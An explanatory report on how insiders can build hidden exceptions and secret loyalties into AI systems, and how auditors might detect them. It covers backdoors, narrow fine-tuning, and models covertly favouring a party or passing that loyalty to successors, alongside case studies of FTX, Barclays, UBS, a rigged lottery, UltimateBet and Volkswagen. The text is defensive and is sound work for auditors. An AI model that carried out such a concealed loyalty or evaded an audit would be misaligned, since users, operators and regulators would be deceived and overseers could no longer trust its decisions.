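# Detecting hidden exceptions that insiders build into AI systems

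## What a hidden exception is and where it can sit in an AI system

A hidden exception is an undisclosed rule or learned behaviour that makes a system treat one party better than its stated rules allow. Ordinary software has long had them. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wrote one into its code for its sister firm, Alameda Research. AI systems can have them too, and they can be harder to find because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from specific lines of code.

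Suppose a bank rents a large language model from an AI laboratory and sets it up as an assistant to review business loan applications. The bank's written policy is to refuse any business whose repayments would take more than 40 per cent of its yearly cash flow. The assistant applies that limit to every applicant except one haulage company, which it passes at up to 55 per cent. Nobody has told the loan officers, the other applicants or the regulator about the exception.

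The haulage company is the favoured party, meaning the person, company or state that a hidden exception benefits. Research papers usually call it the principal. Whoever arranged the exception was probably an insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the system, from a contractor to the chief executive. In this case, the laboratory and the bank both have insiders, since people at either can change how the assistant behaves.

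The activation condition is the circumstance in which the exception takes effect. Here, the haulage company must be the applicant and its repayments must come to between 40 and 55 per cent of its cash flow. If they come to 30 per cent, the company passes under the stated rule like any other applicant, so a tester who tried only applications well within the limit would see no difference.

Researchers use the term "secret loyalty" for a model's undisclosed, deliberately caused tendency to advance a favoured party's interests. "Hidden exception" is a broader term that also covers a line in a settings file that leaves the model itself unchanged, and favouritism that nobody intended. For example, xAI said that its chatbot Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions was unintended.

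Researchers disagree somewhat about which insiders matter most. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, places the greatest risk with the leaders of AI projects. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, rank foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only "moderately likely". Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. They also worry about junior engineers, who handle the training data and the model directly and attract less notice. The two rankings overlap, because a state may well gain access by recruiting an employee.

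### The layers of a deployed system

What the bank's staff think of as "the assistant" is a stack of parts, and the exception could sit in any of them.

The bottom layer is the trained weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A laboratory first sets them by pre-training the model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. Outsiders can therefore influence the weights by publishing material that the laboratory later collects, though Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the effect they want. Changing the weights file directly requires access inside the laboratory. Crude changes are easy to spot, because weights set to zero stay visibly at zero and random noise makes the model's measured error jump compared with saved earlier versions. But such changes damage the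 model, and an insider doing a favour for a haulage company wants the assistant to work well. The more relevant worry is that an insider replaces the approved weights with a separately trained copy. A checksum, a short code that comes out differently if a file has changed, exposes this swap if somebody recorded the code for the approved version and compares the two, but it cannot show whether the approved version already contained a hidden exception.

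Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model to change its behavior. It uses much smaller sets of examples, most of them private, so tampering with them usually takes an insider. The laboratory's training staff can do it, and so can the bank if the laboratory lets customers fine-tune models. Banerjee and Aarne make the plausible guess that laboratories vet this data less strictly than public text because they expect attacks from outside. A fine-tuning run leaves behind a dataset, a log and a new version of the weights, if the company keeps them. It can also leave traces in the model's internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in this activity, and that simple tools can identify the subject from them.

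The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator (the business running the product, here the bank) places before every conversation with the model. Anyone at the bank who can edit the assistant's configuration can change it in a minute, without retraining the model or knowing anything about machine learning. A hidden exception added this way leaves a sentence in plain English, and an entry in the edit history if the bank keeps one.

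Many assistants also work from retrieved material, which is documents that the software looks up and adds to the model's input when a request comes in. For the loan assistant, these might be the credit policy and the notes on each customer. This layer is often the one that the most people can change, since anyone who can edit those documents can change it. A branch manager who writes "treat as pre-approved" in the haulage company's notes may have created an exception without touching the AI system. The document's edit history is one trace of this. A record of which passages the software retrieved for which application is more useful, but many operators will not have thought to keep one.

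Tool permissions are settings that determine which actions a model may take, for whom and on which data. The bank might let the assistant approve small loans by itself but require a human signature for loans above a certain sum. An administrator could waive that requirement for the haulage company, which would then get its loan without human review, even though the model would judge every customer the same way. A change like this leaves an entry in a configuration file or an access-control system.

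The last two layers are the safety filters, which check requests and answers, and the routing, which decides which model handles a request. The laboratory's engineers usually control both, though a bank can add its own. The two layers can be closely connected. The AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate AI systems called classifiers in front of it. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The company tells users when this happens and said it affected under 5 per cent of sessions. In August it cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but kept the product's name the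 same.

A filter change leaves behind a new classifier version or threshold, while a routing change leaves behind a rule in code and, ideally, a log of which model answered each request. If someone sent the haulage company's applications to a more lenient model, the loan officer might still see the usual product name on screen.

### Why an exception in the weights has to be inferred

If the bank's programmers had written the exception into ordinary software, the code would contain a line that compares the applicant's name with a stored one and picks a higher limit. A reviewer could search for the company's name, or for any limit other than 40, and then work out from the code exactly when the exception applies, without running the program. Reviewers do sometimes miss such lines.

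A model's weights don't contain explicit rules that an examiner could read. Banerjee and Aarne explain that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, while an advanced AI model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data. Examples slipped into that data can bias the model's answers without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system. The same weights produce the decisions on the haulage company and on everyone else, so an examiner can have the entire file and still not know how the model treats one applicant.

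That leaves two ways of finding out. In a black-box test, the tester uses only the model's inputs and outputs, submitting applications and looking at the decisions. In a white-box test, the tester also examines the weights or the internal activity, meaning the values the model computes while producing an answer. Either way, the tester has to infer whether there is an exception. A hundred clean decisions show only how the assistant handled those hundred applications, and if all of them were well under 40 per cent, they could not have revealed the exception.

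System prompts and retrieved documents fall in between. Anyone with access can read them, but an English sentence is less exact than a line of code. "Take long relationships into account" might be harmless guidance, or it might in practice help only one customer, so a reviewer also has to test how the model responds to it.

### Bias, backdoors and open privileges

Three other things look a lot like hidden exceptions, and an investigator who confuses them will run the wrong test.

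General political or commercial bias is the easiest to find. An assistant that is lenient with all large borrowers is biased, perhaps badly, but the bias has no particular beneficiary. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of tampering because it shows up consistently, so an evaluator can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. Agreeing on what counts as neutral is harder. The line between bias and secret loyalty is also less clear than their classification suggests. Their own example is a model with a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, which is an identifiable beneficiary. If someone introduced that slant deliberately and concealed it, it is a secret loyalty as well as a bias, even though a simple test would catch it.

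A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a specific trigger switches on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the standard kind as a fixed trigger tied to a fixed result. The result, such as faulty code, need not favour anyone. According to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who plants a secret loyalty instead supplies a goal, such as advancing a company's interests, and the model works out what serves that goal in each situation. To do this, the model needs some internal representation of the company and what would help it.

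Neural Cleanse, an established detection method, looks for the smallest change to an input that will push a model towards a given answer. If a suspiciously small change is enough, there is probably a trigger behind it. When a loyalty depends on the model's own judgement, there may be no such change to find. However, the list of parties that someone would bother to favour is finite, while a trigger could be almost anything. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider at the leading laboratories. These are rough guesses, and each candidate takes a lot of work to check, because a tester has to separate steady favouritism from noise across many kinds of situation. Still, a tester can investigate whether a model is loyal to a specific party, such as its developer.

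Loyalties probably also take more training data than backdoors. In one experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and the essay on backdoors argues that a goal that has to carry over to new situations should need more. Lamerton and Roger, who planted loyalties in small models to test audits, found some evidence for this. Their models learned a fixed-trigger behavior, used for comparison, within 1,000 examples and learned the loyalty more slowly. How much more data a broad loyalty would need is unknown. An ordinary backdoor lasts only as long as the model that contains it, but a loyal model that helps train its successors might pass the loyalty on. It would have to interfere with the training process to do so, so defenders at least know where to watch.

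Some trained-in triggers have legitimate purposes. In *Position*, Li and Kim (2026) discuss models that release privileged knowledge only to users who present a credential. People have called these mechanisms "positive backdoors", but Li and Kim want to drop that label and treat them as insecure until rigorous testing shows otherwise. The technique is much the same whether the purpose is good or bad, so finding a trigger is not enough to establish a hidden exception, and the investigator must also ask who knew about the trigger.

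Special treatment is common, and a hidden exception differs from the ordinary kind in being undisclosed. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. An approved biomedical laboratory will therefore get answers that the general public will not. This favourable treatment is deliberate, but it is not hidden, because Anthropic has published what the privilege is, who it is for and how to apply.

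It would become a hidden exception if a customer got the looser safeguards without going through the programme, or if the company quietly loosened them in some other field for a friend. To check for this, an auditor would have to compare individual accounts with a precise statement of the privilege, and descriptions of this one already differ slightly. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that Mythos does not have the safeguards, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety documentation, called them "more permissive".

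Partiality in an AI system can be proper when it is open. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) studies AI agents that act for one person in dealings with others, and treats loyalty to that person as the agent's job. It also uses the word "principal", but without implying secrecy. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish open loyalties from secret ones. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that the developer documents in its published specification for the model. These checks can't address a secret loyalty, so finding one takes technical work.

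### How broadly it activates and how freely the model acts

Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and secret loyalties at different points on a single spectrum, while Kwon and colleagues use two dimensions. According to the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, activation breadth ranges from a narrow, attacker-defined trigger to the model continuously assessing the context. Action space breadth ranges from one pre-specified action to actions the model chooses using its own judgement. The loan assistant can illustrate each of the four combinations of these extremes.

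| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A certain reference code on an application makes the assistant approve it. | The assistant behaves normally until a password appears, then helps the haulage company however it can. |
| **Continuous assessment** | The assistant considers in every file whether the outcome matters to the haulage company. Whenever it does, the assistant applies the 55 per cent limit. | The assistant looks for openings in every file. It might soften one summary, or raise doubts about a competitor's accounts in another. |

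Many cases would fall between the extremes. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model loyal to Kim Jong Un that behaves normally except in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions, where it nudges people towards the North Korean government's view. The model acts on its loyalty only on these subjects, but it has a good deal of freedom in what it writes about them.

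The second dimension matters because the two kinds of breadth cause different problems for a tester. A tester might find the password and still not know what the model will do once it is entered. The assistant that always applies the same looser limit has no trigger to find, but the favour recurs, so it should show up in the figures once there are enough borderline applications to compare. The bottom right-hand corner has neither a fixed trigger nor a repeated action, so the tester has little choice but to start from a list of parties whom someone might have wanted to favour.

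## Hidden exceptions in finance

The FTX case is unusually well documented because the engineers who wrote the code later testified about it. Sam Bankman-Fried ran the FTX exchange, which opened in May 2019, and owned most of it. He also owned 90 per cent of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of FTX's customers. Under FTX's terms of service, customers kept title to the assets in their accounts and FTX could not borrow them. But FTX's software let Alameda borrow those assets and take them off the exchange, and by November 2022 over $8 billion was missing.

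Much of the detail comes from lawsuits by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Regulators write complaints to win cases, so a complaint is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but the main points of these complaints have held up. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, and Nishad Singh, its head of engineering, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and testified against Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and called the government's evidence "robust", as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). The court also let an $11 billion forfeiture order stand, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary, *U.S.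 v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

### The privileges in FTX's code

FTX let customers trade with borrowed money, and its software had several checks to stop them from losing more than they could cover. Five privileges exempted Alameda's account from these checks.

The best-known example is FTX's "allow negative" flag, which let an account make a trade without holding the assets to pay for it. According to the CFTC's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nishad Singh* (2023), Singh wrote the feature in 2019 and other FTX executives later extended it to Alameda's trading accounts. According to the SEC's complaint against Singh (2023), the feature first applied to non-trading accounts that recorded money owed to FTX, where a negative balance is normal. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried ordered the code that let Alameda's balance go negative, and an update in about May 2020 that helped exempt the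 balance from any collateral requirement. The only other accounts that could go negative were a few that Bankman-Fried also controlled.

A negative balance would have been of limited use if the money had to stay on the exchange. In 2019, Singh also wrote a feature called "can withdraw below borrow", which let an account withdraw borrowed assets. The CFTC says executives extended this feature to Alameda too, and that Bankman-Fried typically gave the orders for Alameda's privileges.

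The third privilege was an exemption from automatic liquidation. When a customer's collateral fell below a set level relative to its positions, FTX's software sold the positions without the customer's approval. FTX advertised this feature to customers and regulators as a reason to trust the exchange. The SEC alleges that in about May and August 2020 Bankman-Fried told Wang, Singh and other engineers to exempt Alameda, and that no other customer had a complete exemption. The engineers wrote the exemption into the code in several places, some of them redundant. In August 2020 Singh added an alert for when the software would otherwise have liquidated Alameda, so that Alameda could move assets in. Wang replied that this was unlikely ever to happen.

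Alameda's orders also went through faster. The CFTC's earlier complaint, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2022), gives the fullest account. Large traders connected their own programs directly to FTX, and for most or all of them, orders passed through FTX's whole routing system. Alameda's orders skipped part of it and arrived several milliseconds sooner, a long time in high-frequency trading. They saved more time because the software did not check whether Alameda had the assets to pay, whereas if another customer sent several orders at once, it checked them one after another. This second saving seems to have been a by-product of Alameda's other privileges, since there is little point in checking the balance of an account that may go below zero. The CFTC alleges that Wang and other executives built the faster handling at Bankman-Fried's direction and, in its later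 complaint, that Singh was at least partly responsible for it.

The last privilege was the credit line, which the SEC alleges Bankman-Fried had Wang and Singh set up and repeatedly raise. Alameda reached its limit at least once, and according to the CFTC, Bankman-Fried responded by having the limit set so high that Alameda would probably never reach it again. It ended up at about $65 billion. FTX said it held about $15 billion in assets across its platforms in 2021, so the limit was more than four times what Alameda could have borrowed.

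These features mattered most in combination. In May and June 2022, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and Alameda's lenders demanded repayment. Alameda did not have the cash, so it drew several billion dollars from FTX to pay them. An ordinary customer who tried this would have failed the asset check or hit a borrowing limit, and the software would have sold the customer's positions as their collateral shrank.

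Nobody could have found most of this by testing FTX as a customer. The exceptions applied only to Alameda's accounts, so a suspicious trader who tried to overdraw their own account would have seen the published rules enforced. Reading the code would have helped much more. The liquidation exemption was in the code, but the credit limit was a number in FTX's database, so a reviewer with only the code could have learned that accounts had credit limits but not that one of them was $65 billion.

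### What FTX said in public

According to evidence at the trial, the change that let Alameda's balance go negative was made on 31 July 2019, the same day Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's. The SEC's complaint places the change "in or around August".

The two events show that FTX was denying Alameda's special treatment from the start, when correcting the statement would have done the company little harm, but they do not show that Bankman-Fried was already planning to take customers' money. The SEC itself says that Wang and Singh did not write the code for that purpose, and that Singh gradually came to understand how Alameda was using it.

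In about July 2022, after Alameda had drawn the billions for its lenders, Bankman-Fried still told the Wall Street Journal, "There are no parties that have privileged access." Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, said the firm got the same treatment as other market makers. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried made similar statements directly to investors, who put more than $1.8 billion into FTX.

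### The account that hid $8 billion

Besides the credit line, customers' money reached Alameda in one other way, which began as a makeshift banking arrangement. This arrangement shows how a debt can disappear from view without anyone deleting it.

When FTX opened, it had no bank accounts for customers' deposits. Customers depositing dollars wired them to accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a subsidiary called North Dimension. Singh built North Dimension a website that did not mention Alameda. Alameda's staff credited each deposit to the customer's FTX account by hand, so the customer saw the right balance even though Alameda had the money.

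Alameda therefore owed FTX whatever customers had paid in this way, a debt that reached about $8 billion. FTX's ledger recorded it under an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com" ("fiat" means government-issued money), so the debt looked like FTX's own business. FTX had opened proper bank accounts for customers by about August 2020, but it left the earlier deposits with Alameda, and some customers kept wiring money to the old accounts.

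In mid-2022 Singh and other engineers tried to work out how much of the balance was Alameda's. They moved Alameda's share to another account, and FTX's software automatically began to charge interest on it. According to the SEC, someone then directed Singh to move it again, to an account that would not be charged interest. Bankman-Fried later called this account "our Korean friend's account".

According to the CFTC, the Korean account was technically a sub-account of Alameda's main account. But unlike Alameda's other sub-accounts, it was not identified by an Alameda email address, and its note in FTX's system read "FTX fiat old". It also had the same kind of "allow negative" flag and the same exemption from liquidation as Alameda's main account. After the move, someone reading the ledger could no longer easily see that Alameda was $8 billion in the red.

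An auditor who searched the ledger for Alameda's name would probably have missed the debt, because the people who moved it had changed the label. But the account still needed the "allow negative" flag to hold a balance that far below zero, and so few accounts had the flag that a search for it should have found the debt.

### The market-maker defence

At the trial the defence argued that Alameda had the privileges because it was a market maker, a firm that is always ready to buy and sell so that other customers have someone to trade with. The argument has some merit, since a market maker may have to sell a coin before it has bought one, and everyone trading on an exchange could suffer if its software mistakenly liquidated its main market maker. Bankman-Fried testified that he had asked for protection against this after a near miss in 2020, and had not known at the time how the engineers provided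 it. His testimony is weak evidence on its own, because the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, later said that he had repeatedly committed perjury on the stand.

The regulators' own complaints offer better support. The CFTC accepts that Alameda was a primary market maker from the day FTX opened and did other jobs for the exchange. For example, FTX let customers deposit dollars and withdraw stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar, and Alameda converted one to the other. To do this, it needed access to the wallets where FTX kept customers' assets. The CFTC also says that Singh knew of business reasons for at least some of Alameda's access.

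The SEC says that Bankman-Fried also sometimes made Alameda accept worse treatment than other customers so that FTX's finances would look healthier. One possible example is from May 2022, when Singh changed the prices of some past liquidations in which Alameda had taken over the positions, partly to make the losses of FTX's insurance fund look smaller. The SEC also says that FTX later gave other customers one form of the faster access.

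The defence is much weaker at explaining the size of the privileges. FTX's other market makers had neither a $65 billion credit line nor a full exemption from liquidation. A market maker on FTX needs assets on FTX, but Alameda withdrew them to repay its lenders, buy stakes in companies and make loans to FTX's executives. The flag on the Korean account also had no obvious market-making purpose, since the account held a debt from old bank deposits.

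An exchange can announce special terms for a market maker, much as Anthropic publishes who may apply for looser safeguards, but FTX denied that such terms existed. Market-making may well explain why engineers wrote some of these features in 2019, but it cannot explain why the limits on them disappeared or why FTX told customers the opposite of the truth. An auditor who hears a good reason for a privilege should therefore also ask how large a privilege that reason justifies.

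Bankman-Fried has also argued that FTX always had more assets than liabilities. Some of its investments, including a stake in Anthropic, rose in value after the collapse and helped repay customers. Molly White, who covered the appeal in her newsletter, writes that the argument did not persuade the court, partly because of *Kousisis v. United States*. In that 2025 decision, the Supreme Court held that using a material misstatement to trick someone into a contract can be fraud. On that view, FTX's statements to customers when they signed up matter more than how much they eventually got back.

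### How the exception came to light

Some employees found the exception six months before the collapse. FTX's American arm had bought LedgerX, a derivatives exchange regulated by the CFTC, in October 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that LedgerX staff came upon Alameda's special treatment in May 2022 while checking whether they could reuse FTX's code in the United States. They reported it, but it stayed in the code. That August the company dismissed LedgerX's chief risk officer. The timing does not prove that the report led to the dismissal, but it illustrates why people who raise such concerns need protection.

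The LedgerX staff had a practical reason to read the code closely, though they were not looking for fraud. They came from a regulated exchange, where a customer with no effective limit would have looked very odd. They had also joined recently, whereas Singh and Wang had written many of the features and worked directly for the man who ordered them. Finding the exception was easier than getting it removed, because the people with the power to remove it had put it there.

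FTX's financial auditors did not expose it either. According to the SEC, the audited accounts FTX gave investors left out Alameda's credit line. The SEC also alleges that Singh backdated transactions to add $50 million to FTX's 2021 revenue, gave the auditor false documents about them and lied when asked. That was a separate deception, but it shows that an audit is worth little if it relies on records and explanations from the insiders it is meant to check.

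The secret came out through Alameda's finances. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked balance sheet, which showed that a large part of Alameda's assets was FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Customers began to withdraw their money, and by 7 November executives knew that FTX could not pay them all. FTX filed for bankruptcy four days later. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

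It was fortunate that investigators could still examine the code, because staff understood from Bankman-Fried that they should not keep messages, and most chats were deleted automatically after a limited time.

### Barclays: overrides of an automatic rating

The next two cases involve dark pools, which are private venues for trading shares where outsiders cannot see the best orders before those orders are executed. Investors use them to buy or sell large amounts without moving the price against themselves. They worry that fast, aggressive traders will also be in the pool and profit at their expense.

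Barclays ran LX, one of the largest dark pools in the United States. In December 2011 it introduced Liquidity Profiling, a feature that sorted the pool's customers into six categories, from 0 for the most aggressive trading to 5 for the least. A pension fund's broker could choose not to trade with anyone in categories 0 and 1. Barclays advertised the feature as a "sophisticated surveillance framework that protects clients from predatory trading" and said it policed the pool continuously.

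The software relied on a category stored for each customer, which Barclays staff could change by hand. According to the SEC's order, as summarized in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016), Barclays at times moved certain customers, including its own market-making desk, from the most aggressive categories to the least aggressive. The blocking feature still worked as designed, but it used these false ratings, so customers who had chosen to avoid aggressive traders traded with them anyway. Barclays did this to make the favoured customers' orders more likely to go through.

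According to the order, however, most of the overrides moved customers into more aggressive categories. A reviewer who looked only at totals would have concluded that staff were making the system stricter. The New York attorney general, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, gave a harsher account, describing "exceptions for favored high-speed clients". Both accounts can be true, since a few overrides for very active traders could affect a great many trades. To find those few, a reviewer would have needed to know whom each override moved, in which direction, and who gained.

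Barclays also altered a marketing chart that plotted the pool's top 100 participants by size and aggressiveness. In October 2012 it deleted the bubble for its largest aggressive customer, and it kept using the chart until May 2014 with a footnote still describing it as showing the top 100.

Former employees set off the investigation by taking the allegations to the attorney general, FA Magazine reported. Barclays settled on 31 January 2016. It admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million each to the SEC and the attorney general, according to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016). The SEC found that Barclays had not adequately disclosed the overrides or policed the pool continuously as promised.

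### UBS: a feature that only some customers knew about

UBS created a different kind of exception in June 2010, when it added an order type called PrimaryPegPlus to its own dark pool. The software let any customer use it by sending the right codes, but UBS told only some customers that it existed.

The order type let a customer jump the queue for almost nothing. Suppose the most anyone is offering to pay for a share is $50.00, and the least anyone will accept is $50.02. Customers who want to buy at $50.00 wait in line, and the earliest order trades first. With PrimaryPegPlus, a customer could add a percentage of the two-cent gap to its bid. Adding 10 per cent raised the bid to $50.002, which put it ahead of everyone waiting at $50.00 and cost an extra $2 on a thousand shares. When UBS launched the feature, the minimum was only 1 per cent, or 20 cents on a thousand shares. American rules forbid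 trading venues to accept prices in fractions of a cent for most shares, to stop this kind of queue-jumping, and UBS had told the SEC in a confidential filing that it accepted only whole-cent prices.

UBS told customers different things depending on who they were. The SEC (2015), in its order against UBS, found that staff began pitching the feature more than three months before the launch, almost entirely to market makers and high-frequency trading firms. These firms received an updated manual with the codes. When one employee suggested making sure that every customer knew, the head of the dark pool replied that he did not want to "push % of spread to[o] hard to the full subscriber base" until two high-frequency firms had tried it. Another employee cut the part about PrimaryPegPlus out of the technical instructions before emailing them to a prospective customer with whom UBS had had a business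 dispute. That customer later traded in the pool, and UBS never told it about PrimaryPegPlus.

Searching the UBS code for customers' names would not have revealed the favouritism, because the code contained no names. Customers only had to know about the order type to use it, and the unfairness was in what the emails and the different versions of the manual told them. To find it, a reviewer would have had to compare what the software could do with what each customer had been told. Checking the order type against the pricing rule would have been easier, since the manual's own example used an illegal price, $50.002.

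UBS had another undisclosed feature, which could stop an order from trading against market makers and high-frequency firms. It protected only orders placed through UBS's own trading programs, which clients paid for. The bank took about 30 months to tell all its customers about the feature, according to an SEC press release (2015). UBS settled in January 2015, agreeing to pay more than $14.4 million, including a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

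SEC examiners noticed the PrimaryPegPlus order type and questioned whether it was legal, and UBS withdrew it on 11 March 2011, nine months after launching it. By then, about eight of the roughly 35 firms that were customers at its launch had still not heard of it.

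## Hidden exceptions in other software, and how they came to light

Most of the finance cases came to light because an employee or official closely examined how the system worked. In other industries, outsiders who could see only the system's results have exposed hidden exceptions, sometimes years after the software had passed an official check.

### Lottery numbers that were predictable on three dates

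Eddie Tipton worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, a non-profit owned by 37 American state lotteries. He built its random number generators, the computers that pick winning numbers, and wrote their software. According to the Houston Press, he and a colleague often delivered and installed the machines. He later became the association's director of information security. Between 2005 and 2011 he rigged draws in five states.

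The best evidence comes from a Wisconsin investigator's sworn statement, Freymiller's *Criminal Complaint* (2016). Wisconsin's lottery machines contained an altered file that took over when three conditions held: it was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December in a non-leap year), it was a Wednesday or a Saturday, and the draw was after 8 p.m. The software normally relied on unpredictable readings from a Geiger counter. When the conditions held, it instead used values Tipton could work out beforehand, which cut millions of possible results to a few hundred, according to Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*. He gave the list of possible results to a friend or relative, who bought tickets for those numbers.

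A tester could have run one of these machines a million times on an ordinary afternoon and seen only good random numbers. In the three years from December 2007, the file altered four of roughly 310 draws in Wisconsin's Megabucks game, and the numbers from those four draws also looked ordinary.

An outside laboratory had correctly certified the software the association submitted, but Wisconsin's machines were running a different file. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had boasted of switching the files while an outside auditor watched remotely, and that the auditor's check did not reveal the switch. Wisconsin's regular security audits, some of which Tipton attended, also missed the file. At the association's headquarters in Iowa, the machines sat in locked cases under cameras, and staff tossed a coin to decide which of two would supply the numbers. These precautions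 could do little to stop a programmer whose own code was on the machines.

The FBI nearly uncovered the scheme in 2006, when Tipton's brother Tommy tried to exchange a large amount of cash. Tommy said he had won a lottery in Colorado and was hiding the money from his wife. Agents did not know where Tipton worked, and they closed the case.

An attempt to collect a $16.5 million jackpot from the Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010 finally exposed the scheme. Nobody came forward for almost a year, and then lawyers claimed the prize for a trust in Belize without saying who had bought the ticket. Iowa's rules require winners to be named, so the lottery refused to pay. Investigators had video of the purchase from the shop, and when they released it in October 2014, a lottery employee in Maine recognised Tipton's voice.

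A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015 before anyone had found the code. The Iowa machines were blank by then, and prosecutors suggested that he had used a program that deleted itself. But Wisconsin had kept its old machines in locked storage, and in January 2016 analysts reported finding the altered file on them. They recreated the conditions of the four draws on the original machines and got the same winning numbers. This is about as strong as evidence of a hidden exception gets, and it was available only because Wisconsin had kept the machines.

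Iowa's Supreme Court overturned Tipton's 2015 convictions in June 2017, mainly because prosecutors had brought charges too late, according to Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (2017). Six days later he pleaded guilty to a wider charge. *Tipton brothers plead guilty to lottery scam* (Boshart, 2017) reports that he told the judge he had written the code to see if he could do it, and had believed it fell under a "loophole". Curiosity may well explain why he started, but it would not explain why he was still passing on winning numbers years later.

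### Poker accounts that could see every card

UltimateBet was an online poker site where a few accounts could see the other players' face-down cards, while everyone else saw a normal game. The company traced this to unauthorised code that sent the cards to the cheats during play.

The site's regulator was the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, based in a Mohawk territory in Canada. It found that Russ Hamilton, a former world champion who had worked for the site as a consultant, was mainly responsible for the cheating and benefited most from it. In its final decision, the commission identified 23 accounts with 117 usernames and found that the cheating lasted from June 2003 to December 2007, according to Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*.

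Swoboda (2008) credits members of an online poker community, not the regulator, with discovering this. They could not see the site's code, but players can save hand histories, which record the bets and the visible cards in each hand. By pooling these, they could work out how much an account was winning and compare it with what a very good player might win.

Suppose, using invented but realistic figures, that a strong player wins 5 big blinds per hundred hands in the long run (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Luck makes the result of each hundred hands vary, with a standard deviation of around 90 big blinds. Over 3,000 hands, or 30 batches of a hundred, the standard deviation of the average falls to 90 divided by the square root of 30, which is about 16. An account that averaged 100 big blinds per hundred hands over those 3,000 hands would be nearly six standard deviations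 above a strong player's expected result. If results follow a bell curve, luck would produce this less than once in a hundred million tries. The margin needs to be large because anyone who searches thousands of accounts will find a few that were just lucky.

A high win rate does not show how an account is winning, so players also looked at individual decisions. The same method had helped expose similar cheating in 2007 at Absolute Poker, which had the same owner. A player there complained about a tournament and received, perhaps by accident, a file showing every player's hidden cards. The mathematician Michael Shackleford studied the file and found that the winner kept bluffing when opponents had weak hands and folded good hands when an opponent had a better one.

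UltimateBet's exception stayed in the software after the site changed owners. According to Gaming Intelligence, the cheating began with people associated with the site before Tokwiro acquired it. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* dates the purchase to 2006 and reports that the new owner denied knowing about the cheating. If that is true, Tokwiro ran the site for a year or more without noticing the exception.

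Estimates of the damage grew as people kept investigating. The company first said the cheating began in March 2006, then changed the date to January 2005. The regulator moved it back to May 2004, and finally to June 2003. In September 2008 the Kahnawake Gaming Commission (2008) put refunds so far at $6.1 million, and the following year it raised its estimate of the amount taken to $22.1 million. An investigator who has found an exception should probably not trust the first start date anyone gives.

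### Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen's exception was the reverse of Tipton's, because its diesel cars complied with emissions rules only when they were being tested.

American law limits a car's emissions of nitrogen oxide, a harmful exhaust gas, and a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. The certification test follows a set laboratory procedure. Volkswagen's software detected the procedure from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software then turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the EPA's *Learn About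 Volkswagen Violations*.

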